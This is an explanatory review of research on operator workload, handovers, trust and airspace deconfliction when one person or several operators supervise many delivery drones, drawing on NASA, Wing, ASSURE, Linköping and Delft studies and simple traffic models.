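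Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied the number of drones in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*. The team, which included two researchers from Langley, showed videos of a control screen to ten people who had a drone licence or at least ten hours' experience. One set of videos showed six delivery drones and the other showed 12. The participants rated their workload after each of five stages, from planning before departure to the return flight. The average rating was 8.8 with six drones and 10.3 with 12, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061).

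This is poor evidence that doubling the fleet makes no difference. The participants only watched, and the higher average with the larger fleet suggests more work. Six drones may also have been too many already, since one participant commented, "I would say four is the cutoff." The analysis adjusted for differences between the five stages but not between people. If some participants rated everything as hard and others everything as easy, that variation could have hidden a consistent increase in each person's ratings.

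### The study behind the "lack thereof"

In July 2025, people from government, industry and universities met at Langley as the m:N Working Group. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) lists a talk by Julie Adams on the "effects (or lack thereof)" of N on workload and situation awareness in her team's study with Wing's pilots.

In the first session, Adams and colleagues gave each of the six pilots an average of 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the group. In the second, the average was 76. An algorithm estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60, using data from a chest strap, an eye tracker, armbands and microphones. Estimated workload averaged 28.5 and 29.4 in the two groups with fewer drones, and 29.2 with 76. The pilots clicked and scrolled less when they had more drones, averaging 206 interactions per session, compared with 263 when they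 had fewer.

Little of the pilot's work in this experiment grew with the number of drones, so Adams and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Each session had three encounters with crewed aircraft and one change in the weather, regardless of fleet size. The pilot only had to decide whether to pause the whole service, because the researchers had removed the other main command, "land now", from the test.

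The utilisation formula predicts this result. Four events an hour is a rate of 0.13 events per aircraft-hour with 30 drones and 0.05 with 76. Multiplying each rate by the number of drones gives four events an hour, so both fleets need the same amount of intervention. The experiment also showed that watching more healthy drones takes little extra effort.

The result could be different if each aircraft added to the operator's work. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft on instrument routes around San Francisco Bay. The aircraft shared the airspace with conventional traffic and followed existing air traffic control procedures. NASA and Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi, measured response times to calls, task delays, workload and situation awareness. The operator must answer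 controllers' calls separately for each aircraft, so tripling the fleet could roughly triple the radio work.

The order of the sessions may also have hidden an effect of fleet size in the Wing study. Every pilot had the smaller fleet first, and many said they had not known what to expect. The pilots' ratings of their own workload fell in the second session, when they had more drones but also more practice.

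Another possibility is that the workload measure was not sensitive enough. Scores were slightly lower with two crewed aircraft than with one, which is hard to explain if the measure closely follows demand. However, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), a study of exercises at US Army urban training sites, used a similar algorithm and found that the swarm commander frequently crossed the overload threshold while using the robots for missions. Adams told the working group that workload in swarm operations depended on the need to communicate, not on the number of aircraft.

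### Pilots who missed the wind

In the first session, four of the six pilots made a serious mistake that the averages don't show. About eight minutes before the end, the wind in the weather report rose from 12 to 22 knots, a change that appeared as new figures in a line of coded text. The pilots were supposed to pause deliveries, but about two minutes later these four had not, and three still had not after more than five minutes. Only one of the four made the same mistake in the second session, when the problem was low cloud. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning.

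Even so, the pilots scored between 93 and 96 per cent on situation awareness. These scores are less impressive than they look, because pilots could answer many of the 18 questions in each session correctly without noticing anything important. When asked which aircraft was the most erratic, they could name any aircraft on the screen and be right, except in the blocks with crewed aircraft encounters. When asked whether they expected the service's status to change, the correct answer was always "no" until the weather changed. A pilot who always gave these answers would get at least 14 questions right, or 78 per cent.

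This lapse shows that a pilot can have a normal workload, look at the right screens and still miss the one item that requires action. It does not contradict the finding about fleet size, because adding more drones would not necessarily have made the wind harder to notice. But the same delay exposes more aircraft to the wind with 76 drones in the air than with 30. An alarm for wind above the operating limit would have been a simple remedy.

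### Emergencies in a computer model

Adams was also the first author of ASSURE's work, which modelled the kinds of problems that the Wing sessions left out. The researchers used IMPRINT Pro, a program that adds up the mental and physical demands of a series of tasks, to simulate a supervisor watching up to 100 delivery drones in cruise. They assumed that the effort of watching grows with the logarithm of the number of drones, because people can scan a group more efficiently than a series of single objects.

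Adams and colleagues later used a version of this formula to predict the results with Wing's pilots:

workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here n is the number of drones, ln is the natural logarithm and a is the workload of watching one drone. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises this figure by about 17 per cent, whereas it would rise by about 150 per cent if it were proportional to the number of drones. But the full model predicted average workloads of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well into the overload range, when the measured averages were about 29. Its absolute numbers are therefore a poor basis for setting a limit on N. ASSURE's finding that workload depends mainly on the number of drones is also partly a result of this formula, which makes workload rise with every drone added.

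ASSURE compared different responses to emergencies in 11,700 simulated trials with three kinds of event: a lost control link, a mid-air collision and an emergency in the airspace that forced drones to land. Workload rose only a little in the best case, in which the supervisor immediately handed the affected drones to a specialist in unexpected events. It rose more in the worst case, in which the supervisor dealt with the lost link or collision while still watching the rest of the fleet.

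The airspace emergency instead reduced workload, because the supervisor no longer had to watch the drones that had landed. ASSURE also modelled a wandering mind as a 10 per cent drop in workload. A low workload score can therefore result from an emergency or an inattentive supervisor, so regulators should not treat it alone as evidence of safety.

ASSURE did not model the specialist's workload, even though unresolved events would queue for the specialist. If a company had 5,000 drones and each had one unexpected event a week, there would be about 714 events a day. Even if the drones resolved nine in ten themselves, about 71 a day would reach the specialists, and a storm could cause many of them at once.

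The researchers also left out simultaneous events and events that trigger others. They had planned a human-in-the-loop simulation but dropped it in 2021, partly because no suitable systems were available. The ASSURE model therefore includes faults in particular drones but no real people. The Wing study did involve real people, but it had no faults that become more numerous as the fleet grows.

A better experiment would give every drone the same chance of a fault. A fleet of 76 would then produce about two and a half times as many faults as a fleet of 30, and some would overlap. The researchers could record how long each faulty drone waited for attention and whether the operator dealt with the most urgent fault first. Both measures relate more directly to safety than a workload score does.

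### Passing a drone to a colleague

In other slides, NASA says that handovers and increasingly autonomous systems make m:N operations possible. In the queueing model, if four operators share 80 drones, the ratio is still 20 per person, but the average wait drops from 90 seconds to about eight because at least one operator is usually free. With 144 drones, or 36 per person, the average wait drops from 13.5 minutes to about three.

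Sharing gives no such benefit in a storm if all 80 drones need separate attention at once. Each of the four operators then has 20 to deal with, and the last drones still wait 28.5 minutes. A crew of four with 400 drones therefore copes better than one person with 100 on an ordinary day, but not when every drone needs individual help. To prepare for that situation, the company needs drones that can manage without an operator, effective group commands, or a smaller fleet in doubtful weather.

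These figures depend on the assumption that any operator can take over any drone instantly. In practice, the new operator has to find out where the drone is, what is wrong and what the first operator has already tried. Both operators also have to know who is in control at each moment. Otherwise they might send conflicting commands, or each might assume the other is acting.

The crew also has to decide which aircraft to pass on. At the 2025 meeting, Politowicz presented Langley's approach of moving the "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator, who can concentrate on it while the first operator keeps the healthy ones. This takes only one handover, but the person who receives the faulty drone has not seen the problem develop. Keeping the faulty drone and passing on the other 19 would preserve that knowledge but would require many more transfers. For a problem that takes 90 seconds to fix, any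 handover may be a waste of time, so the Langley team also considers how quickly the operator can finish the task and whether it needs sustained attention.

Researchers have begun to study these burdens directly. *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* describes an experiment with manual and assisted handovers during contingencies. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to examine how coordinating several operators makes the job more complex. Such data could replace the assumption of instant handovers in the calculation above.

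### Trust and practice

An operator with 20 or more drones has to trust the automation for most of the flight. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who trusted the automation more were more willing to let it handle the flight to the customer, the delivery and the return. Workload and self-confidence did not predict these preferences. The statistics overstate the certainty of the link with trust, because each analysis treated 20 ratings from ten people as independent. Trust and willingness to delegate are also both opinions, and the experiment did not test whether the more trusting participants would have noticed a fault in time.

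Trust is useful when it matches the reliability of the system, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dulchinos and colleagues varied that reliability. The pilots in the wildfire simulation rated their trust in the control station at about 4.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.3 without it. The researchers could have learned more about trust if the assistant had sometimes recommended the wrong play.

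ASSURE identified 18 ways that working with automation could lead a supervisor to make a bad decision. Four involve hardware or software failures. The other 14 come from people trusting the automation too much or too little, or misunderstanding it. ASSURE suggests that training or clearer decision aids could help with those 14.

An older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, suggests what such training might include. People in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine system while doing other tasks. Some did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes midway through the experiment. Afterwards, they caught significantly more automation errors than people who had left the task to the automation throughout. A supervisor can't fly 100 drones by hand but could regularly practise diagnosing faults in a simulator.

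The FAA's waivers for Wing, Zipline and Manna require training in eight areas, including abnormal procedures, avoiding other air traffic and teamwork. The required areas don't include handling several faults at once, although companies may cover it in their own courses. The waivers don't apply to training flights, which must follow the ordinary Part 107 rules and are therefore limited to one drone at a time. A pilot permitted to supervise 100 drones can practise supervising a fleet only in a simulator.

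Simulator training may become more important as the job changes. Three of Wing's six pilots in the study had a conventional pilot's licence, but ASSURE's industry experts thought that future supervisors might have only a high-school education and some training. A useful exercise for them would start with a quiet shift and then, without warning, simulate a storm affecting every drone on the screen. The instructor would time how long the last drone waited for the supervisor's attention.

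## City airspace shared by several drone operators

Drone companies that serve the same streets have no common supervisor. When a storm reaches a city, a delivery company can recall its own drones but not a competitor's. The companies therefore use software that reserves airspace before each flight and changes any plan that conflicts with an earlier one. Companies around Dallas already do this daily, though probably at low traffic densities. Reservations resolve conflicts between plans but offer little protection once a drone deviates from its plan.

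### Reserving airspace before take-off

Petty and Ghatas, in *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, describe the procedure at NASA's Langley Research Center, where pilots use the MPATH ground control station:

1. The pilot loads a flight plan, and MPATH draws a volume around it with limits in latitude, longitude, altitude and time.
2. The pilot submits this volume to a service supplier, either for a later start or for immediate departure.
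3. The supplier compares it with the volumes it has already accepted. If there is no conflict, it accepts the new volume and shows it to other connected operators. If there is one, it rejects the plan and the operator has to change it.
4. When the flight starts, the pilot activates the volume. The drone reports its position, and the supplier checks that it stays inside.
5. After the flight, the pilot closes the operation, which frees the airspace.

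Companies that use different suppliers get the same protection only if the suppliers share their customers' reserved volumes of airspace, so that each supplier checks new plans against every company's flights. Suppose one company has reserved the air above a crossroads at 200 feet from 12:03 to 12:05, and a competitor files a plan to cross there at 12:04. The competitor could leave two minutes later, cross at 300 feet or fly around the reserved area.

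Smaller volumes let more flights fit in the same airspace. In NASA's first tests, each flight reserved all the air above and below its route, according to *Evaluation of Early Ground Control Station Configurations* by Dao, Martin and colleagues. Later versions let operators divide a plan into segments and stack flights at different heights. If a five-minute flight reserves each fifth of its route for one minute instead of the whole route for five minutes, it takes up a fifth as much airspace over time. Real volumes need margins for wind and late departures, so the reduction is smaller. Cutting the margins makes room for more flights but makes it easier for a gust to push a drone out of its volume.

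Changing a rejected plan by hand is difficult because fixing one problem can leave or create another. In *Usability of pre-flight planning interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues asked 16 people to check the plans of four simulated drones on two experimental displays. In one task, eight of them had to route a drone around fishermen beside a creek. All eight recognised the hazard, and most moved one waypoint north to avoid it. This cleared the path, but the drone still had a low-battery alert, and only two participants had considered how their change would affect the battery. In other cases, the new route ran into a hazard that had not been on the map before.

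Software that checks only for other drones could choose a route that is clear of traffic but too long for the battery, so the planner has to check traffic, battery and risk to people on the ground together. Feldman and colleagues suggest offering operators several acceptable routes to keep them involved in the decision. They also cite a 1994 experiment by Layton and colleagues in which one design led 40 per cent of the commercial pilots to choose a poor plan, although they could have explored others.

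### Shared airspace around Dallas

In July 2024, the FAA authorised several commercial drone operators to share the same airspace for the first time, approving flights by Wing and Zipline in the Dallas area (FAA, 2024). Dallas Innovates' *Drone History Made in North Texas with First FAA-Approved Commercial Flights* reports that the two companies first tested the system in separate airspace and received permission to share only after thousands of flights.

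Wing later began sharing airspace with Flytrex, another delivery company. Wing calls this the first time that two American drone delivery services have used the technology in daily operations over a shared area. Their systems exchange planned flights and adjust the paths without manual coordination between the companies. The exchange follows an industry standard, ASTM F3548-21. DroneLife reported that, by Flytrex's count, 17 service suppliers and operators were taking part in the FAA's evaluation of such services in January 2026.

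By June 2026, Flytrex and other operators had nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, according to a company announcement in sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). That is about 330 a day. If those flights were spread evenly over twelve hours and lasted ten minutes each, fewer than five would be in the air at once. This looks like light traffic, although lunchtime and evening peaks would be busier and the total may leave out flights that didn't overlap with another operator's.

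Flytrex's total also counts flights rather than conflicts. It shows that competitors can routinely share airspace, which was in doubt a few years ago. To judge how the system will cope with more traffic, a regulator would need to know how often the software had to change a plan and how often a drone left its volume of airspace.

### Ten times the drones, a hundred times the conflicts

A simple model shows why density matters. Suppose N drones fly at the same height over an area A, in random directions and without regard to each other. A conflict occurs when two of them come within a distance R. Seen from one drone, another moves at a relative speed v and sweeps out a strip 2R wide, so in an hour the pair has 2R × v ÷ A conflicts on average. There are about ½N² pairs, which gives:

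conflicts per hour = ½N² × 2R × v ÷ A

If drones must stay at least 50 metres (0.05 km) apart and fly at a relative speed of 60 km/h in an area of 100 km², each pair has 0.06 conflicts an hour. Ten drones then produce about 3 conflicts an hour, and 100 drones produce about 300, or one every 12 seconds.

The utilisation formula for a single fleet uses a fixed number of interventions per drone. In shared airspace that number grows with traffic, because every new drone is one more for all the others to avoid. If a person needed 90 seconds to resolve each conflict, 10 drones would create four and a half minutes of work an hour, and 100 drones would create seven and a half hours of work an hour. Eight people would then be working almost constantly, even if the conflicts arrived at regular intervals.

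Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) write in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* that drones over a city would cross a controller's screen much faster than conventional aircraft, because the distances are shorter, and that many conflicts could arise in a short time.

Strategic deconfliction moves these encounters to the planning stage, where they still have to be resolved. In busy airspace, the 300 conflicts an hour become up to 300 changes of plan, and a change can cause a new conflict with a third flight. The changes lead to late deliveries and longer routes.

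### Sorting traffic by height and direction

Altitude layers reduce the number of pairs of drones that can meet. If 100 drones divide equally among four layers, each layer has 25 drones and about 19 conflicts an hour, so the total falls from 300 to 75. But conflicts grow with the square of traffic, so doubling the number of drones would require four times as many layers to keep the total constant, and the airspace below 400 feet soon runs out of room for more layers.

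Sorting the layers by direction helps more, because drones heading roughly the same way approach each other slowly. If each of the four layers is reserved for drones flying towards one quarter of the compass, the average relative speed falls by about 60 per cent, and conflicts drop to about 30 an hour, a tenth of the original number. Air traffic controllers who discussed layers with Lundberg and colleagues thought separating directions by height would be easy to implement.

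These gains apply to cruising flight. Drones also have to climb and descend through the layers, mostly near the places where they collect parcels. Traffic bunches there, but in the model it is evenly spread. If the same 100 drones flew randomly within 20 km² instead of 100 km², they would have 1,500 conflicts an hour.

A fixed one-way route lowers drones' speed relative to each other and moves crossings to a few known places, where planners can stagger the flights. But it packs drones into less space, so a late or faulty drone meets others sooner. Lundberg and colleagues also discussed merging rules, under which drones from several lanes take turns, as cars do when a road narrows.

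Layers also depend on everyone measuring height in the same way. Where the ground is 200 feet above sea level, a drone 400 feet above sea level is 200 feet above the ground. If one operator measures from sea level and another from the ground, two drones with different altitudes in their plans may be at the same height. NASA's crews ran into this problem repeatedly between 2015 and 2019.

### When a drone leaves its volume

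A drone may have to leave its reserved volume because of a fault, an approaching aircraft or an order to return home. It then becomes "non-conforming", and the earlier coordination of flight plans no longer keeps it away from other drones. Petty and Ghatas write that separation may then depend on human intervention or on avoidance software in the drones.

In the traffic model, if 100 drones had perfectly separated plans and one flew straight home through the others, that drone would have about six conflicts an hour, or 0.3 during a three-minute flight. If one drone in 100 were always off plan, ten times as much traffic would mean ten strays, each among ten times as many neighbours, and conflicts would rise from six to about 600 an hour. Planning greatly reduces the number of conflicts in flight, but that number still grows with the square of traffic.

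In a storm, all the drones might turn back at once. If 100 drones flew in random directions, they would have 25 conflicts in five minutes. The real number would probably be higher, because many would converge on the same few landing sites. A group command such as "return to base" solves the supervisor's problem within one fleet, but it can create a traffic problem between fleets if several companies give it at the same time.

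Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and Robinson, a helicopter manufacturer, disagree about how to divide the work between strategic deconfliction (planning before flight) and "dynamic" deconfliction (changes during flight). The calculation above suggests that cities will need both. Planning removes most encounters, but a plan filed an hour earlier cannot include an ambulance helicopter diverted to a street accident.

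When a drone strays from its planned route, its pilot has to choose between landing at once, returning directly and retracing the route. The other pilots need to know which drone is off plan and where it is going, so that they can decide whether to let their own avoidance software handle it. American and European rules partly determine what a supplier must tell them.

### Five pilots in two control rooms

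NASA staged such failures in the Multi Operator Technology Assessment (MOTA), a human-in-the-loop simulation at Langley. Petty and Ghatas collected data from ten NASA employees who had already trained on the equipment. Five took part in each run, three in one control room and two in another, as if they worked for different operators. Each supervised one simulated eight-rotor drone. The simulation connected real autopilot hardware and a real flight computer to a computer model of the aircraft.

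Two onboard programs could act without the pilot. ICAROUS watched for other traffic and avoided it, usually by climbing or descending. Safe2Ditch flew the drone to a nearby emergency landing site. The pilot could switch off either program at any time but could not switch ICAROUS back on.

The pilots flew five 40-minute scenarios a day over four days and changed stations each day. In two scenarios, everything went to plan. In the third, one drone had to make an emergency landing and cut across another's path. In the fourth, a drone had to return home at once, and the direct way back led through a geofence. The fifth combined both emergencies. After each scenario, the pilots rated their workload and performance from 1 to 10 and their agreement that they had good situation awareness from 1 to 7. The averages were:

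| Scenario | Mental demand | Own performance | Awareness of own drone | Awareness of other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 3.85 | 7.69 | 5.79 | 5.77 |
| Overlapping routes | 4.08 | 7.20 | 5.69 | 5.67 |
| Emergency landing | 3.97 | 7.50 | 5.62 | 5.56 |
| Immediate return | 3.95 | 7.57 | 5.86 | 5.58 |
| Both emergencies | 3.81 | 7.68 | 5.82 | 5.68 |

Petty and Ghatas conclude that workload was low throughout and rose slightly as the scenarios became more complex. Ratings of physical demand fit that conclusion, rising from 2.44 to 2.68, but mental demand was highest when the routes overlapped and nothing went wrong, and lowest when there were two emergencies.

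The results do not show that emergencies are easy. The scenarios came in the same order every day, so the pilots had warmed up by the fifth one, and by the fourth day they had already seen it three times. Averaging the ratings also hides one pilot's difficulty. In the third scenario, one pilot had the emergency, another had a drone in the way, and the other three had fairly ordinary flights. If the first pilot's rating had risen by three points, the group average would have risen by only 0.6. The pilots had no secondary tasks either. Petty and Ghatas treat the results as exploratory, partly because of the fixed order and partly because researchers filled in for some absent participants and answered the questionnaires.

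Pilots in MOTA also never had to replan around a competitor, the hardest part of sharing airspace before take-off, because the researchers gave them departure times at which the supplier would accept their plans. The simulation had five drones in the air, which is closer to the estimate for Dallas than to the traffic over a crowded city.

### Good ratings and missing information

The pilots' comments are more useful than their scores. They said the supplier's display gave them a good picture of other traffic, but they wanted it to mark which aircraft was off plan. They also asked for tail numbers, so they could talk to the right pilot, and for details of what another drone would do in an emergency. A person needs this information when the reservation system has stopped working, yet the awareness ratings stayed between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. In the study with Wing's pilots, awareness scores were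 also high even though pilots missed changes in the wind.

The automation was also hard to follow. Pilots wanted to know where Safe2Ditch was taking the drone, what path it would follow, and which aircraft ICAROUS was avoiding. Without that information, a pilot who sees the drone turn sharply cannot tell a correct manoeuvre from a fault. Software errors in the simulation did make drones skip waypoints and breach geofences.

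Warnings from the supplier could get in the way of the controls. Some pilots had little time to read them and dismissed them quickly to get back to their aircraft. A larger warning would make this worse. The message has to appear where it doesn't block the controls, and stay available after the pilot has dealt with the immediate problem.

Some participants thought the automation, ICAROUS, increased risk when it acted near take-off and landing sites. The researchers had told the pilots to activate it after leaving a site and disable it on approach. This prevents sudden avoidance manoeuvres close to the ground but removes automatic protection where drones from different operators are most likely to bunch together. A busy site would need another safeguard, such as wider gaps between arrivals.

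### What NASA's flight tests had already found

Between 2015 and 2019, NASA and its partners tested the drone traffic management system in about 2,000 flights. The flights were divided into five series of increasing difficulty, from box patterns over open country to emergencies in city centres. Wolter, Martin and Jobe (2020), in *Human-system interaction issues and proposed solutions*, compared surveys, interviews and observations from the last four series and found the same kinds of problems from year to year.

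In 2016, eleven crews flew drones with early versions of the software at Reno, Nevada. Crews commonly had four regular members for one drone, far from the ratio of one pilot to 100 drones. In some crews, one person handled both the ground control station and the messages from the traffic system. In others, two people split these jobs, and the person handling messages sometimes had to wait for a gap in the crew's routine to pass them on, which delayed some take-offs.

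Dao and colleagues found similar workload in the two arrangements, with average ratings of 3.9 and 3.6 out of 7. Situation awareness was better where one person did both jobs, perhaps because that person could follow the traffic messages without looking away from the map. This is weak evidence, because the comparison rests on only 32 awareness ratings and the crews also differed in their companies, aircraft and software. In MOTA, the traffic information was part of MPATH itself, which saved a screen, but pilots complained that other operators' flight paths cluttered the display.

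Message clutter had become a problem in the 2017 tests and grew with the traffic. By 2019, crews could receive messages about their own flight, other flights, conflicts, negotiations, closed airspace and emergencies. One participant counted more than 80 negotiations. Crews ignored messages that looked like duplicates and missed others hidden behind newer ones. Individual messages also often contained too little information to act on, and crews looked for a second opinion before deciding.

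In 2019, one site trained people with no piloting background to operate a fleet. They did not always understand two- or three-word alerts or recognize which response was safe. Earlier crews, many of them pilots of conventional aircraft, could rely on ordinary aviation practice. Future supervisors without a piloting background could have the same trouble.

The height problem arose because some systems measured from the ground, some from mean sea level and some from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. When the traffic system unexpectedly rejected a plan because of an altitude conflict, operators usually had to resolve it by voice. Doing so is slow with two drones, one above the other, and unworkable with 300 conflicts an hour. The height problem is the easiest to fix, since everyone can adopt the same reference.

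Disagreements about procedure are more fundamental. Wolter and colleagues quote a participant whose team had arranged to "always decline re-plan negotiation requests and always accept intersection requests". An intersection request presumably asks permission for two volumes to overlap. The rule saves time and suits the company that follows it. If every company followed it, none would move a flight for another, and drones would enter overlapping volumes with only in-flight avoidance to separate them.

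Wing and Flytrex have automated the exchange that overwhelmed those crews, but someone still has to decide what the software may refuse. Two companies can settle this between themselves, but a common rule becomes more important with 17 participants. That rule has to cover whose flight gives way as well as how the computers exchange data.

### Six levels of control

Lundberg and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden studied how such decisions constrain each other. In a first workshop, four people with backgrounds in air traffic control, airports and drones tried a simulator of city drone traffic and raised 19 potential problems. They repeatedly mentioned "The Computer in Brussels", their nickname for a central system that controllers obey and cannot influence. The researchers then wrote a scenario about Sam, a fictional controller who manages drones over a Swedish city, and discussed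 it with five people experienced in air traffic control.

They analysed her work with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and automation control something together. It sorts decisions into six levels:

| Level | Question | Example in drone traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Framing | What kind of situation is this? | Crossing routes are a conflict between two companies |
| 5. Goals | What should improve? | Fewer conflicts, or less noise |
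| 4. Values | How much is enough, and what gives way? | Accepting slower deliveries for less noise |
| 3. General plans | Which type of solution? | A geofence around a delivery hub |
| 2. Implementation | How does it apply here? | The exact position of that geofence |
| 1. Physical control | Where is each object, and how should it move? | Steering one drone |

The analyst then plots every perception, decision and action on a chart the researchers call a Score, with the six levels from top to bottom and time from left to right. It shows how long each step takes and whether a person spends the time choosing goals or adjusting details.

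In the plotted episode, two companies plan to deliver parcels from neighbouring hubs at the same altitudes. The operator starts a simulation of both services and after 66 seconds fast-forwards to see the traffic fully developed. Orange crosses mark predicted conflicts over the hubs and between them. The operator puts a geofence around each hub that admits only its owner's drones, then runs the simulation again. This removes the conflicts over the hubs but not those between them. The operator resolves the rest by moving one company to other flight levels, checks again, and finishes at 3 minutes and 23 seconds.

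That time is weak evidence of how quickly a working controller would do the task, since the researchers played the scenario themselves and had designed both the problem and the tools. The more interesting result is that the operator repeats the same cycle four times, judging the whole situation, making a specific change, inspecting its effect and then judging the whole again. In the original scenario, Sam did this with the drones already in the air. The researchers moved the task to before the services started, which gave her time to think.

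Sam would have less time with an ambulance helicopter. At 200 km/h, it covers more than 11 km in 3 minutes and 23 seconds, enough to cross the 100 km² area in the traffic model. The controllers in the second workshop concluded that if a person could not react in time, the job would have to be automated or delegated. Experiments such as Delft's, in which tower controllers supervise automated drone traffic, are a better source of reaction times than Sam's fictional scenario.

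### How automating one decision removes another

The helicopter example also shows how a design choice can limit the controller years later. Lundberg and colleagues built their simulator for free flight, in which drones choose their own paths around geofences. When workshop participants discussed the helicopter, they suggested a dedicated tube of airspace as one solution. If the finished system did not support tubes, a controller who saw the need for one could not create it, even if the rules gave her the authority to do so.

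Displays have a similar effect. The simulator marked predicted conflicts but not noise or crowds on the ground, so it drew attention to conflicts and did not help anyone who thought noise was the real problem. Adding an optimiser that minimised the number of predicted conflicts would build the same priority into the automation. The controller could still object, but would have no data to support the objection.

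Low-level control can also get in the way of higher-level control. A person who could steer every drone would be too busy to plan, so the researchers deliberately gave Sam no control over individual drones. She can change a geofence, a flight level or a whole service. The researchers argue that this limit can increase her autonomy by leaving her free to plan.

The argument holds only if Sam can make those higher-level choices. According to the researchers, rules and regulations govern much of the top three levels, so she works mainly on levels 2 and 3. If software later took over placing geofences as well, she would keep her title but only watch the traffic. Removing manual steering makes room for better decisions, but somebody has to assign those decisions to her and give her the means to carry them out.

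The loss of direct control is also most serious when one drone leaves its volume. Moving a whole service to another height because of one faulty drone would disrupt dozens of normal flights. Sam therefore has to rely on the company that flies the faulty drone, and again faces the problem in MOTA of working out whose drone it is and what it will do next.

The American system has no central manager like Sam. Each company chooses its own trade-offs, so one company's level 4 decision, such as a rule to "always decline", affects all its competitors. The controllers in Sweden also noticed that nobody had established a principle for who gets priority. A central manager could enforce one, at the risk of becoming the "Computer in Brussels". Without a manager, the companies or the regulator have to agree on a principle in advance.

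### An assistant for the traffic coordinator

One of the six prototypes in the European research project HAIKU was a digital assistant for urban air mobility coordinators, whose job is much like Sam's. The assistant was meant to help with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and non-standard situations, according to Linköping University's *HAIKU*. Linköping led this part of the project, with support from the Swedish air navigation service LFV, and built on its existing traffic simulator.

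CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that HAIKU had run a first validation session for all six assistants by February 2024, but it gives no results. The project had also drafted a framework for human-AI teaming that extends the six levels of control. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists the project's planned outputs, which include a second validation report and an assessment of each AI model's accuracy, with fallback strategies in case a model performs unacceptably.

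The coordinator's assistant has to demonstrate more than accuracy. If it handles repetitive tasks well, the coordinator will get less practice, as Bainbridge warned. The assistant may also recommend a geofence when the situation requires a response its designers never included. A trial could test both problems in one session. After a long quiet period, a competitor's drone would deviate from its flight plan near a busy hub, and the assistant would recommend an action that would send the drone into other traffic.

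## Delft's experiments with tower controllers supervising automated drone traffic

At Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, Dominik Janisch put licensed air traffic controllers in a role similar to the one the Linköping researchers had imagined and played themselves. *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Janisch, 2026) reports three human-in-the-loop simulations in which software routed the drones and a tower controller closed or reopened airspace, while crewed aircraft landed and took off among the drones. By the third simulation, the controllers had a display that helped them spot conflicts, but several drones still came too close to crewed aircraft.

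### Drones near a runway

Two of the experiments used Rotterdam The Hague Airport, which lies between the two cities and handles roughly 80 to 170 flights a day. A drone carrying medical samples straight from a hospital in The Hague to one in Rotterdam would cross the path of landing aircraft. Drones stay below about 400 feet and most crewed aircraft fly higher, so height alone keeps them apart over much of the area. The exceptions are near the runway and around medical helicopters, which leave the airport in any direction, fly low and land beside hospitals and motorways.

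Janisch distinguishes two ways of preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Segregation keeps them in different blocks of airspace, while separation keeps them a minimum distance apart within the same block. European drone rules rely on segregation and allow air traffic control to move the boundary between blocks at short notice, which is called dynamic airspace reconfiguration. The rules do not specify which controller should do this, and Janisch assigned the task to the tower controller.

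When a helicopter is about to leave for a road accident, for example, the controller activates geofences along its path, and the drone traffic system sends drones around them. Once the helicopter has passed, the controller removes the geofences and the drones return to shorter routes. The controller is responsible only for the crewed aircraft and, in the original concept, never steers a drone.

The controller still has to anticipate what the drones will do, because the same geofence affects them differently. A medical drone can usually fly around it, but a drone inspecting a railway has to stay close to the track, so a geofence across the track may force it to wait or end the inspection. Battery charge also limits which routes a drone can take.

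The display therefore showed these limits on a map similar to a radar screen. When the controller selected a drone, the map showed its planned route and the area it could reach on its remaining battery. If the drone is 8 km from its destination and can fly another 10 km, it can pass through any point as long as the distance to that point and then on to the destination totals no more than 10 km. These points form an ellipse, which in still air extends 3 km to either side of the direct route at its midpoint (√(5² − 4²) = 3). If a row of geofences spans the ellipse between the drone and its destination, the drone cannot get there on its remaining battery.

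In this approach, called ecological interface design, the interface displays the limits that apply to both people and software, so that a person can judge a situation the designers did not foresee.

### Nine controllers with one tool

Janisch, van Aken and Borst (2022) described the first display in *Ecological Collaborative Interface for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management and Tower Control*. No official minimum distance between small drones and crewed aircraft existed at the time, so they adopted a horizontal minimum of 600 metres from earlier research. They left height out of the experiment.

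Nine licensed controllers, five of them active in towers, took part from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. A grid of geofences covered the map, and clicking a square closed or reopened it. The controllers could not give orders to any aircraft, crewed or not. Each completed eight five-minute runs, one for each combination of four kinds of traffic and two square sizes (1 nautical mile and 1 km wide). The software used A* search to find routes around closed squares. Without geofences, every drone and crewed aircraft would have come into conflict once.

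As Janisch had expected, the controllers first closed enough airspace to make the crewed aircraft safe, then reopened squares to shorten the drones' detours. He was surprised that most of them also used geofences to steer the drones. They would close a square in front of a drone to make it pass behind a landing aeroplane, much as controllers on long-distance routes direct one aircraft behind another.

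Some controllers went further and surrounded a drone with closed squares of geofences so that it had to circle on the spot, because they had no way to tell the software to make it wait. They knew that the runway approach would be clear again shortly, so a brief wait was better than a long detour. The software didn't have this information and planned as if every geofence would stay in place indefinitely.

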